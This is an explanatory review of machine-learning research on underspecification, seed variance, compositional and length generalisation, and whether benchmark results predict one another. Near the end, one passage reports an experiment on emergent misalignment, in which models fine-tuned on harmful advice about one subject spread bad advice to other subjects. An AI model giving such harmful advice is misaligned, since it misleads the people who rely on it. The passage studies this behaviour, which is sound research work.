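The main explanation for these failures is underspecification, where many rules fit the training examples equally well but lead to different answers on other inputs. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second. Under a word rule, the answer is "yes" if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, while under a role rule it is "yes" if both sentences describe the same action, done by the same person to the same person.

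| | First sentence | Second sentence | Word rule | Role rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The doctor visited the lawyer yesterday | The doctor visited the lawyer | Yes | Yes |
| Training | The judge called the actor twice | The judge called the actor | Yes | Yes |
| Training | The doctor visited the lawyer | The doctor paid the lawyer | No | No |
| Training | The judge called the actor | The judge called the senator | No | No |
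| Test | The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | Yes | No |

Both rules get every training example right, but only the role rule gets the test example right. A million more examples of the same kinds would not help a learner choose between the rules. A single training pair with the roles reversed would rule out the word rule, at least for a learner that had to get every example right.

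D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to the whole training procedure. A procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Their simplest case is a forecast of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others per day, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

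β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. An illness with β = 1.3 that lasts one day and an illness with β = 0.4 that lasts ten days both grow at a rate of 0.3. In the standard equations, however, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 40% at the peak of the second. Which pair of values a program returns depends on the value of D from which it starts its search.

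D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from what they call structural failure. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a model trained on the photographs relied on the marks. Relying on them improves accuracy on such photographs, so every well-trained copy should have the same flaw. The changed-rule failures in the table are similar, because any accurate model of Californian incomes will be wrong about Puerto Rico. Underspecified training can instead produce copies that fail in different ways, which researchers can check for by retraining the model with different seeds.

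D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on pixelated ones. A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its copies' scores still varied about nine times as much on these as on ordinary photographs.

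The researchers found the same pattern in tables of genetic data. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so either can stand in for the other in a model. They built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye, each from a different selection of variants. All the models were about equally accurate on British people, who had supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other populations, and the rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

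### One hundred copies of BERT

The sentence pairs above are a simplified version of a real experiment. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether the second sentence follows from the first. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer, which gives the answer. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose word-matching rules. In the HANS examples below, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and guessing would be right half the time.

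| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A researcher who had trained only one copy could have concluded either that BERT usually detects a swapped subject and object or that it never does, and the MNLI score would not have shown that other copies behaved differently.

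The last row shows that copies can also agree on a wrong answer. Training may still have underspecified the rule, because a network design can favour one of the competing rules so strongly that every copy learns it. In CoinRun, for example, training left the goal open, but the agents generally went to the right. Agreement between seeds is therefore not good evidence that training settled the rule, although variation between them is good evidence that it didn't.

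The competing rules don't have to fit the training data exactly. In some MNLI pairs, the sentences share most of their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, and all 100 copies got some of these wrong. If such pairs are rare, a model can use something like the word rule and lose very little accuracy.

Later work on the same copies suggests that they had learned different solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the copies that did relatively well on these pairs and the copies that relied on something like word matching lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter values with low training error surrounded by values with higher error. McCoy and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent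 networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a few generalised well, so training could find a good solution.

Smaller differences between seeds may be noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a different sentence-pair task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but it would be only an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. The range from 0% to 66% on swapped subjects is far too wide to be this kind of noise.

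Greater size may make training more consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged during training, then became more alike again late in training for larger models but not for smaller ones. Across 50 pretraining runs, *PolyPythias* (2025) found that models of the same size usually had similar accuracy, with two exceptions among those with 410 million parameters. But these comparisons mostly concern ordinary text and standard tests, and the BERT copies also agreed on a standard test. They therefore leave open whether large models trained with different seeds agree out of distribution, and few groups can afford to pretrain a large model many times to find out.

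If ambiguous data are the problem, more varied training should help more than extra examples of the same kinds. Moisio and colleagues tested this on sentence structure as well as on SCAN's verbs. They measured variety by counting the different rules that can build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one rule, and "a cat on a mat" from another. Adding new kinds of noun phrase to COGS's training set helped Transformers with prepositional phrases attached to subjects, which are among the hardest cases in COGS. They found that this kind of variety was as closely related to success on new structures as to success on new uses of words. They conclude that structural generalisation had looked harder for Transformers because the training sets contained many words but few structures.

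### Distractors, new combinations and depth in one test

Failures are hard to compare across testbeds because the tasks, networks and training sets all differ. *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) introduces gCOG, a benchmark that tests three kinds of shift with one type of task. Each input combines an instruction with a 10 × 10 grid of coloured letters. A simple instruction is to say whether there is an orange "t", or where the blue "z" is. A more complex one joins such tasks with a condition: if there is a pink "t", give the location of the blue "z"; otherwise, give the shape of the green object. The researchers trained six network designs from scratch, so pretraining could not have exposed them to the test material.

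| Shift | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 1 to 5 irrelevant objects | 10 to 40 | Excellent with cross-attention, much weaker in most other designs |
| New pairs of question and object | Some pairs | Other pairs | Over 97% with cross-attention, over 78% in every design |
| New combinations with one condition | Some combinations | Other combinations | 65.7% for the best design, 54.1% for the next best |
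| Deeper instructions | No condition or one | More conditions, one inside another | At or below chance in every design |

Cross-attention lets a network use one input to decide which parts of another matter, here using the instruction to pick out objects in the grid. It helped with distractors, plausibly because a network that can select the relevant object should be less affected by 40 others. Adding layers to an ordinary Transformer also improved its results on distractors and new combinations. Neither change helped with deeper instructions, nor did encoding the distance between symbols instead of their absolute positions.

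Ito and colleagues suggest that a network can handle a new combination just by putting different items into a familiar structure, but has to build a new structure to follow a deeper instruction. They think current Transformers have no mechanism for building one. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because its largest network had only four layers and had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. The training data also contained only two depths, so a network could fit all the data by learning one procedure for simple questions and another for questions with a single condition. It would then have no procedure for anything deeper.

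Underspecification and limited computation can therefore produce the same score. Training on more varied depths would help with underspecification, but not if the network has too few layers to carry out the right rule. Results on parity and binary multiplication suggest that limited computation is sometimes the cause.

### What the training objective changes

Researchers usually fine-tune a model on these benchmarks by training it to predict each symbol of the correct answer from the symbols before it. Exact-match scoring, however, depends on the whole answer. Fu and Liu asked whether reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, would work better. The table shows exact-match scores, averaged over three runs, with a reward of 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for any other.

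| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | With reinforcement learning | Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
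| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score by 1.1 to 6.6 points. A second reward, which gave partial credit for the right symbols and the right pattern, had similar effects overall. Its largest benefit was for Llama on SCAN's length split.

The gains came mainly from ranking answers better. In a separate analysis, Fu and Liu let each version of Llama try every question ten times, counting a success if any attempt was right. On SCAN's length split, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 11.0% with one attempt to 23.8% with ten, while the score of the version trained with partial credit rose only from 23.9% to 24.4%. On CFQ's third MCD split, both versions scored between 83% and 84% with ten attempts. Fine-tuning alone therefore produced a model that could reach nearly all the same correct answers but often gave a wrong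 one first.

Those wrong answers also looked more like the training data. On CFQ and GeoQuery, Fu and Liu examined the three-symbol sequences in each model's incorrect outputs, leaving out any that belonged in the right answer. The sequences from the model that had only been fine-tuned were more common in the training set. This suggests that training a model to imitate answers symbol by symbol encourages it to reuse familiar fragments, and that rewarding whole answers partly corrects this.

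The change of objective did little for the commands that neither version could solve, and more than three quarters of the long SCAN commands remained unsolved after ten attempts. The share solved, at most about 24%, is again close to the 20% of test commands that don't combine "around" with "thrice", so that missing combination may explain much of the failure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Reinforcement learning was unstable from scratch, so every model that received it had first been fine-tuned on correct answers.

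Another experiment suggests that the effect of a reward depends partly on what it encourages a model to write before answering. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and asked about their consequences. For example, if the model had learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it had to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers helped much more when the model reasoned in writing before it answered. The benefit extended to a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning.

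Questions that could be answered only by reversing a single fact remained hard. For instance, a model trained to give a fictional celebrity's description from the name still struggled to give the name from the description. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the model could sometimes suggest candidates and check them, but that its checks were unreliable. It did much better when the original facts were in its input, so the facts were enough to answer the question.

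### Can a learner be wrong about an ambiguous rule?

People also fail on long or odd inputs. One HANS example begins "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which leads many readers to think that the actors presented the doctors. The BERT copies got between 2% and 13% of such examples right. Without human scores on the same sentences, it is hard to tell how much of this failure is specific to the model. In Lake and Baroni's experiment with invented words, people did worse when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

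Another objection is that the training examples don't determine a single correct answer. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, and the word rule fits the four training pairs as well as the role rule does. A model that learns the word rule has fitted the data correctly but has not learned the rule the tester had in mind. On this view, researchers who call the result a failure are blaming the model for their own choice of examples.

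Geiger and colleagues proposed a standard of fairness that addresses this objection by requiring the training data to show every operation with every possible input. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict. They note that all three structural types in COGS fall short of it, yet regard them as reasonable tests. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues define a property "sufficient" for fairness but elsewhere call it a minimal requirement. If the property is only sufficient, a test can lack it and still be fair. Standard networks failed even on data that met the fairness standard.

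Copies of BERT trained on the same examples gave opposite answers about swapped subjects and objects, which weakens the objection further. The data and network design together did not determine any one rule, whether the tester's or another that a critic could defend as equally reasonable.

D'Amour and colleagues give a more practical reply with the idea of a contract, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave. They retrained a model for detecting diabetic eye disease ten times and found that its accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. A clinic with that camera needs the model to work on its images, even if the training images gave no reason to expect that it would. If the model fails that test, the clinic can't rely on it as it is, though the failure doesn't show that the model learned badly from its data,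 and the remedy may be to train it on images from the new camera.

The objection has more force when researchers use a low score to compare machines with people. McCoy and colleagues argue that people reach similar conclusions about their language despite hearing different sentences as children, a claim they take from earlier linguistics and did not test. People also have knowledge that a network trained from scratch lacks, such as the meaning of "twice", which helps make SCAN's rules seem obvious. But Lake and Baroni's participants still gave the intended answer to most queries when the words were invented and English helped much less, so knowing the vocabulary can't fully explain why people agree with the tester.

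## Whether a result on one test predicts results on another

The same types of failure occur on many testbeds, but a model that does badly on one test won't necessarily do badly on another test of the same type. This matters because researchers can run only a few tests and usually want to know about situations those tests don't cover.

### Counting agreements between rankings

One way to compare two tests is to run the same models on both and see how similar the two rankings are. Researchers call this similarity concurrence and often measure it with Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores.

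| Model | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 20 |

Four models make six pairs. Both tests put A and B above C and D, and C above D, which makes five agreements. They disagree only on whether A is better than B. τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

τ is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if agreements and disagreements are equal in number, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.67 if D scored 2 on the second test instead of 20. High concurrence therefore helps to predict which model will do better on another test, but not how well it will do.

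### Eighteen splits and six models

Sun, Williams and Hupkes used τ in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* to compare 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. Four of the splits are random, and most of the others test new combinations or greater length. SCAN and COGS consist of generated examples. In GeoQuery and Spider, the model has to turn questions written by people into database queries. Spider is larger than GeoQuery and covers many databases.

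They trained six models on every split. Two LSTMs and a Transformer were trained from scratch, while T5 and BART are pretrained language models. The sixth, Neural-BTG, is a network designed to handle new combinations. The table shows average scores on five of the splits.

| Model | COGS, new types | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, length | GeoQuery, random | Spider, new query templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
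| T5 | 82.9% | 95.0% | 14.1% | 92.5% | 39.6% |
| BART | 78.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 89.2% | 21.6% |
| Transformer | 56.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 4.6% |
| LSTM reading in one direction | 21.3% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 74.0% | 1.0% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 14.8% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 78.9% | 2.2% |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 1.9% |

T5 and BART score similarly on COGS but differ by almost 95 points on SCAN's "jump" split. Anyone who had seen only the COGS scores would have expected BART to do nearly as well as T5 on SCAN. BART's failure is also oddly specific to the direction of the task. It scored 67.6% on the "jump" split of a reversed SCAN, where the model gets the actions and has to produce the command.

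The average concurrence between different splits was 0.22, which means that two splits put about nine of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. Random ordering would agree on seven or eight. When Sun and colleagues compared a split with itself, using models trained with different seeds, the average concurrence was 0.76. Chance differences in training therefore explain some of the disagreement between tests, but far from all of it.

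Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high concurrence. Even this count may overstate how well the tests agree, because two unrelated rankings of six models reach that threshold about 3% of the time, which would be roughly four pairs in 153.

Results agreed more closely between the human-written datasets (0.54 on average) than between the generated ones (0.22), and least between a human-written dataset and a generated one (0.19). This could mean that generated data are a poor guide to real language, though the comparison can't show whether the authorship or the task mattered more. Its only human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, also involve very similar tasks, and Shaw and colleagues had split both in the same four ways, whereas SCAN and COGS require quite different outputs from each other.

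Model rankings agreed surprisingly little between tests that share a name. Every dataset had a length split, and concurrence (τ) between these splits averaged 0.16, ranging from −0.09 for GeoQuery and SCAN to 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery. The unidirectional LSTM was the best model on SCAN's length split but came fifth of six on GeoQuery's. The individual values are unreliable, because with only six models, two unrelated tests would have a τ of at least 0.33, positive or negative, nearly half the time. Still, the low average is evidence against treating length generalisation as a single ability that any length test can measure.

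Small changes to a single test could also reorder the models. T5 scored highest on SCAN's "turn left" split, at 70.3%, but fell to fifth, at 20.0%, in a version with invented words. Concurrence between the two versions was only 0.29. Changing the scoring rule also changed the ranking on COGS. T5's spacing differed slightly from that of the correct formulas, so it scored 0% under strict exact match. Ignoring these harmless differences moved it from last place to first.

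Six models are a small sample, and all predate current systems. Researchers also trained or fine-tuned each one separately for every split, which is not how most people use a large language model today. The results are good evidence that tests of the same supposed ability can give sharply conflicting results, but the value of 0.22 may not hold for newer models.

### Accuracy on the line

A much larger body of evidence points the other way. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, nearly all on recognising images, and found that accuracy in distribution often predicted accuracy out of distribution almost perfectly. One of their training sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They tested 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2, a new collection that other researchers had assembled in much the same way.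 A straight line relating rescaled accuracy on the two collections explained 99.7% of the variation between models. For satellite images taken in later years than the training images, the figure was 98.4%.

The models ranged from simple methods that look up the most similar training image to modern networks. Making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more data changed its results on both tests, but the linear relationship between those results stayed the same.

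The rescaling uses the bell curve. Let Φ(s) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below s, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. In the simplest case that Miller and colleagues analyse, the examples of two classes scatter around two centres, and the model separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where s is the strength of the signal it uses divided by the noise. Now suppose that a shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. The new accuracy is then approximately

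Φ((α / γ) · s)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 84% accuracy falls to Φ(0.7), or 76%, and one with 98% falls to Φ(1.4), or 92%, so their ranking doesn't change.

The random movement has little effect because images have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction the model relies on. This no longer holds if someone chooses the direction knowing how the models work. Tests such as HANS are closer to that case because they target a particular shortcut. This may be why the 100 copies of BERT differed so much on HANS despite having nearly equal scores on ordinary test data.

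Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one dataset, models must detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs also weakened the relationship, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. The researchers' theory had predicted this difference, which makes the theory more credible, though they say it can't yet explain why most other shifts produced such straight lines.

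The relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy in distribution do worse outside it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. It also proved that, under certain conditions of this kind, a simple linear model must have a large error outside the training distribution.

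A pattern similar to the original one also appears outside image recognition. More accurate models tended to do better on the held-out domains of TableShift. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that error on familiar text predicted error on out-of-distribution program code better than several measures of the network's internal geometry did.

These results are compatible with the low concurrence between SCAN and the other datasets. Miller and colleagues mostly compared one task before and after a shift, using models that varied widely in accuracy. On SCAN's random split, five of the six models scored between 94.9% and 100%, so their scores differed too little to predict results on other tests. T5 scored lowest of those five on the random split and by far the highest on "jump".

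Where scores on ordinary tests varied, they predicted scores on harder tests well. The random split of GeoQuery had a concurrence of 0.84 with Spider's split by query template, one of the highest values in the 2023 study. A model that is generally better at turning questions into queries tends to do better on many tests of that task, including the harder ones.

### Is anything left after general ability?

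If general ability explains most of the agreement between tests, a high score on one OOD test may add little to what the ordinary score showed. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of 18 splits with current language models, but Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this idea on a related task in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 or fewer examples from one dataset, and then tested the models on seven other datasets.

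They measured accuracy on the familiar dataset and on each of the others at many points during training, then calculated how far each OOD score was from the score expected given accuracy on the familiar data. Suppose models with 80% accuracy on the familiar data usually score 60% on one OOD test and 55% on another. A model with the same familiar accuracy that scores 64% and 52% is four points above expectation on the first and three below on the second. If OOD tests measured a shared ability to generalise, these differences would usually have the same sign.

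Results on one test did not consistently predict results on another. Results on two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the pattern clearer. The scores of the largest model in each family, after fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset, show how uneven the results were.

| Test | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
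|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail, based on science questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing scores 50% on all of these. A researcher with only the SciTail scores would prefer OPT, and one with only the PAWS scores would prefer OLMo2.

Noise may partly explain the absence of a pattern. Several models scored near chance (50%) on some of the tests, which left little real variation to correlate. Boglioni and colleagues also tested only one kind of task and couldn't rule out that some of the test data had appeared in the models' pretraining data. Their advice to use several OOD tests before claiming that a model generalises holds despite these limitations.

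In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (August 2026) compared more models, though not on structured inputs. They asked whether scores on four popular tests of common sense predict scores on eight other tasks that require it, such as recognising an indirect request or tracking someone's false belief. They tested 23 open models from six families, with one billion to 72 billion parameters. To separate common sense from general ability, they controlled for each model's size and its scores on three tests of other knowledge.

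Scores on the common-sense tests consistently improved predictions for only two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether events in a story are physically possible. Predictions for a third task also improved, while gains on three others depended on the measure used. Scores on sarcasm and on a test about emotions in social situations remained hard to predict. A benchmark of social reasoning did not reliably predict social tasks better than a benchmark about physical objects did. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks ranked the models mostly as the originals had and predicted the other tasks no better.

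Some of the tasks have very few items (the one about emotions has 31), so a weak correlation may reflect noisy scores. Gevers and Daelemans therefore provide better evidence for the two strong links than for the absence of others.

A wholly artificial test can rank models much as a human-written one does. bAbI is a set of generated reading tasks, and SQuAD is a set of reading questions that people wrote. Even the best of the original bAbI tasks ranked models almost independently of SQuAD. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) reports that a new task made by mixing several bAbI tasks had a concurrence of 0.78 with SQuAD. Agreement apparently rose because the new task required models to combine skills. This evidence comes from only one pair of benchmarks.

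### When practice on one task extends another

A correlation between scores on two tasks doesn't show that the tasks depend on the same ability inside the model. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct evidence. They trained small Transformers on two or three tasks at once, with short examples of the main task and longer examples of the others, and checked whether performance on the main task also improved at the longer lengths.

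Their main example is addition. To work out 47 + 85, one can add each column and keep only the last digit, which gives 2 and 2, and then mark the columns that produce a carry, here both. Together these give the answer, 132. The researchers trained a network on complete sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards, and on each of the two partial tasks with up to 32 digits. A network trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, while the best networks also trained on the partial tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

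Other tasks had a similar effect. Training on long subtraction problems helped with addition. Training a network to reverse long strings and to swap the case of their letters helped it do both at once. In mazes, training on finding the shortest path helped with writing out a step-by-step search, and vice versa.

Only some related tasks helped. Practice at copying the first number of a long sum did not help with addition, although the inputs had the same format and length. Practice at reversing long strings did not help a network to copy them. Longer inputs alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

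Cai and colleagues then tested which attention heads, the components that move information between positions, each task used. They disabled the heads one at a time and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. When the network did well on longer inputs in the main task, that task usually depended on much the same heads as the extra task. This correlation doesn't prove that sharing heads caused the improvement, but the comparison with copying makes that explanation more plausible.

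The effect was unreliable. Networks that differed only in their random seed got very different results, and accuracy on longer inputs rose and fell during training. Transfer worked best when the longer of the two tasks' training lengths was at most about twice the shorter. Accuracy remained low beyond the longest length in any of the tasks.

Pretraining on ordinary text also helped. The researchers fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Versions with more pretraining did better on longer sums and larger mazes. SmolLM could not add in the required format before fine-tuning, and the maze symbols were new to it, so it was probably not just recalling these tasks, but it is unknown what it carried over from the text.

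### Forecasting a score without the answers

Other researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without having the right answers. One simple method uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar examples. The method finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, then counts how many new examples exceed it. If only 70% do, the forecast is 70% accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead estimates accuracy from how often several models give the same answer.

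*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, mostly of images, using 1,444 trained models. Most methods did well when images were artificially damaged, for example by blur or noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as a new camera location or a different group of people. Earlier studies had mainly tested the methods on artificial damage, which made forecasting look easier than it is.

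Methods that forecast a model's performance from only its inputs and outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which only the rule linking inputs to labels changes. The inputs and outputs stay the same, so the forecast does too. Natural shifts often change both the rule and the inputs, as WhyShift found for census data, which may explain some of the failures in *ODP-Bench*.

Forecasting a model's behaviour after further training is harder still, because the model to be tested doesn't exist yet. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained language models to predict this about themselves. Each model received examples of harmful advice on one subject, such as careers, and a question on another, such as finance. It was trained to give the answer that a copy of itself had given after fine-tuning on those examples. A model with four billion parameters predicted how far bad advice would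 spread to new subjects better than a model that had the same examples in its input but lacked this training. A model with half a billion parameters did worse than simple baselines.

People who have heard of emergent misalignment could have guessed this pattern. The researchers also looked for cases that people could not predict, but failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method is therefore untested on such cases, where a forecast would be most useful.

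### What has to match

The evidence suggests checking whether the shifts are alike before applying a result to another system. Results on new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones were very predictable, whereas results on length splits of different datasets hardly agreed. It helps to describe a shift by what the model has to do differently, such as repeating a familiar step more often, rather than by a general name such as "length".

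For one result to predict another, the models and their training should also be similar. Reward models of 13 and 30 billion parameters from the same family failed on much the same parts of GENIES, but pretraining changed the pattern of results on wildlife photographs and on "jump". *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* reports that the same network design scored 0% on unseen combinations after training on a uniform set of examples, but had some success after training on a more diverse set. The first network's failure would be a poor predictor of the second's performance.

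The strongest reason to expect a result on one test to carry over to another is that the model uses the same mechanism for both, but this is also the hardest reason to establish. Two tasks can look alike and still depend on different parts of a network, as copying and reversing strings apparently did. One way to check is to disable parts of the network and see on which tasks performance drops, but this requires access to the model's internals.

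Predicting that one model will do better than another is a weaker claim, and usually a safer one, than predicting that it will be right 90% of the time. But rankings can also depend on the details of a test. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), changing only the mix of questions in a benchmark moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. In more than half of the comparisons, it also significantly changed where the model tended to rank.

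Suppose a developer trains an assistant on conversations of up to 20 messages and coding sessions of up to 200 steps. In both, the assistant has to keep following an instruction given at the start, such as to use metric units. The developer knows that training on longer related tasks enabled a model to add longer numbers than those in its addition training, and infers that the coding sessions will make the assistant follow such instructions in conversations of 200 messages.

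Both cases involve greater length, but they are only loosely similar. A longer sum repeats the same steps, while a longer conversation may also change topic or include requests that conflict with the original instruction. The coding sessions are ten times as long as the conversations, whereas addition improved most when the lengths were within a factor of two of each other. The training also differs, although Cai and colleagues found the effect in a pretrained model as well as in networks trained from scratch. This gives the inference some support, but the pretrained model was small and the tasks were still sums and strings.

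Nobody in this example knows whether the assistant uses the same mechanism to follow an instruction in code and in conversation. If it doesn't, the long coding sessions may help with conversation no more than copying long numbers helped with addition. The developer could disable parts of the network and check whether both abilities get worse. Even if both rely on many of the same parts, though, the coding sessions might not help with conversation.

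The addition experiment also can't show how often the assistant will forget the instruction, which is what the developer most needs to know. Some of the small networks handled longer sums well, while others trained on the same data did not. The result is a good reason to try this kind of training, but the developer would still have to measure the assistant's behaviour in conversations of 200 messages.
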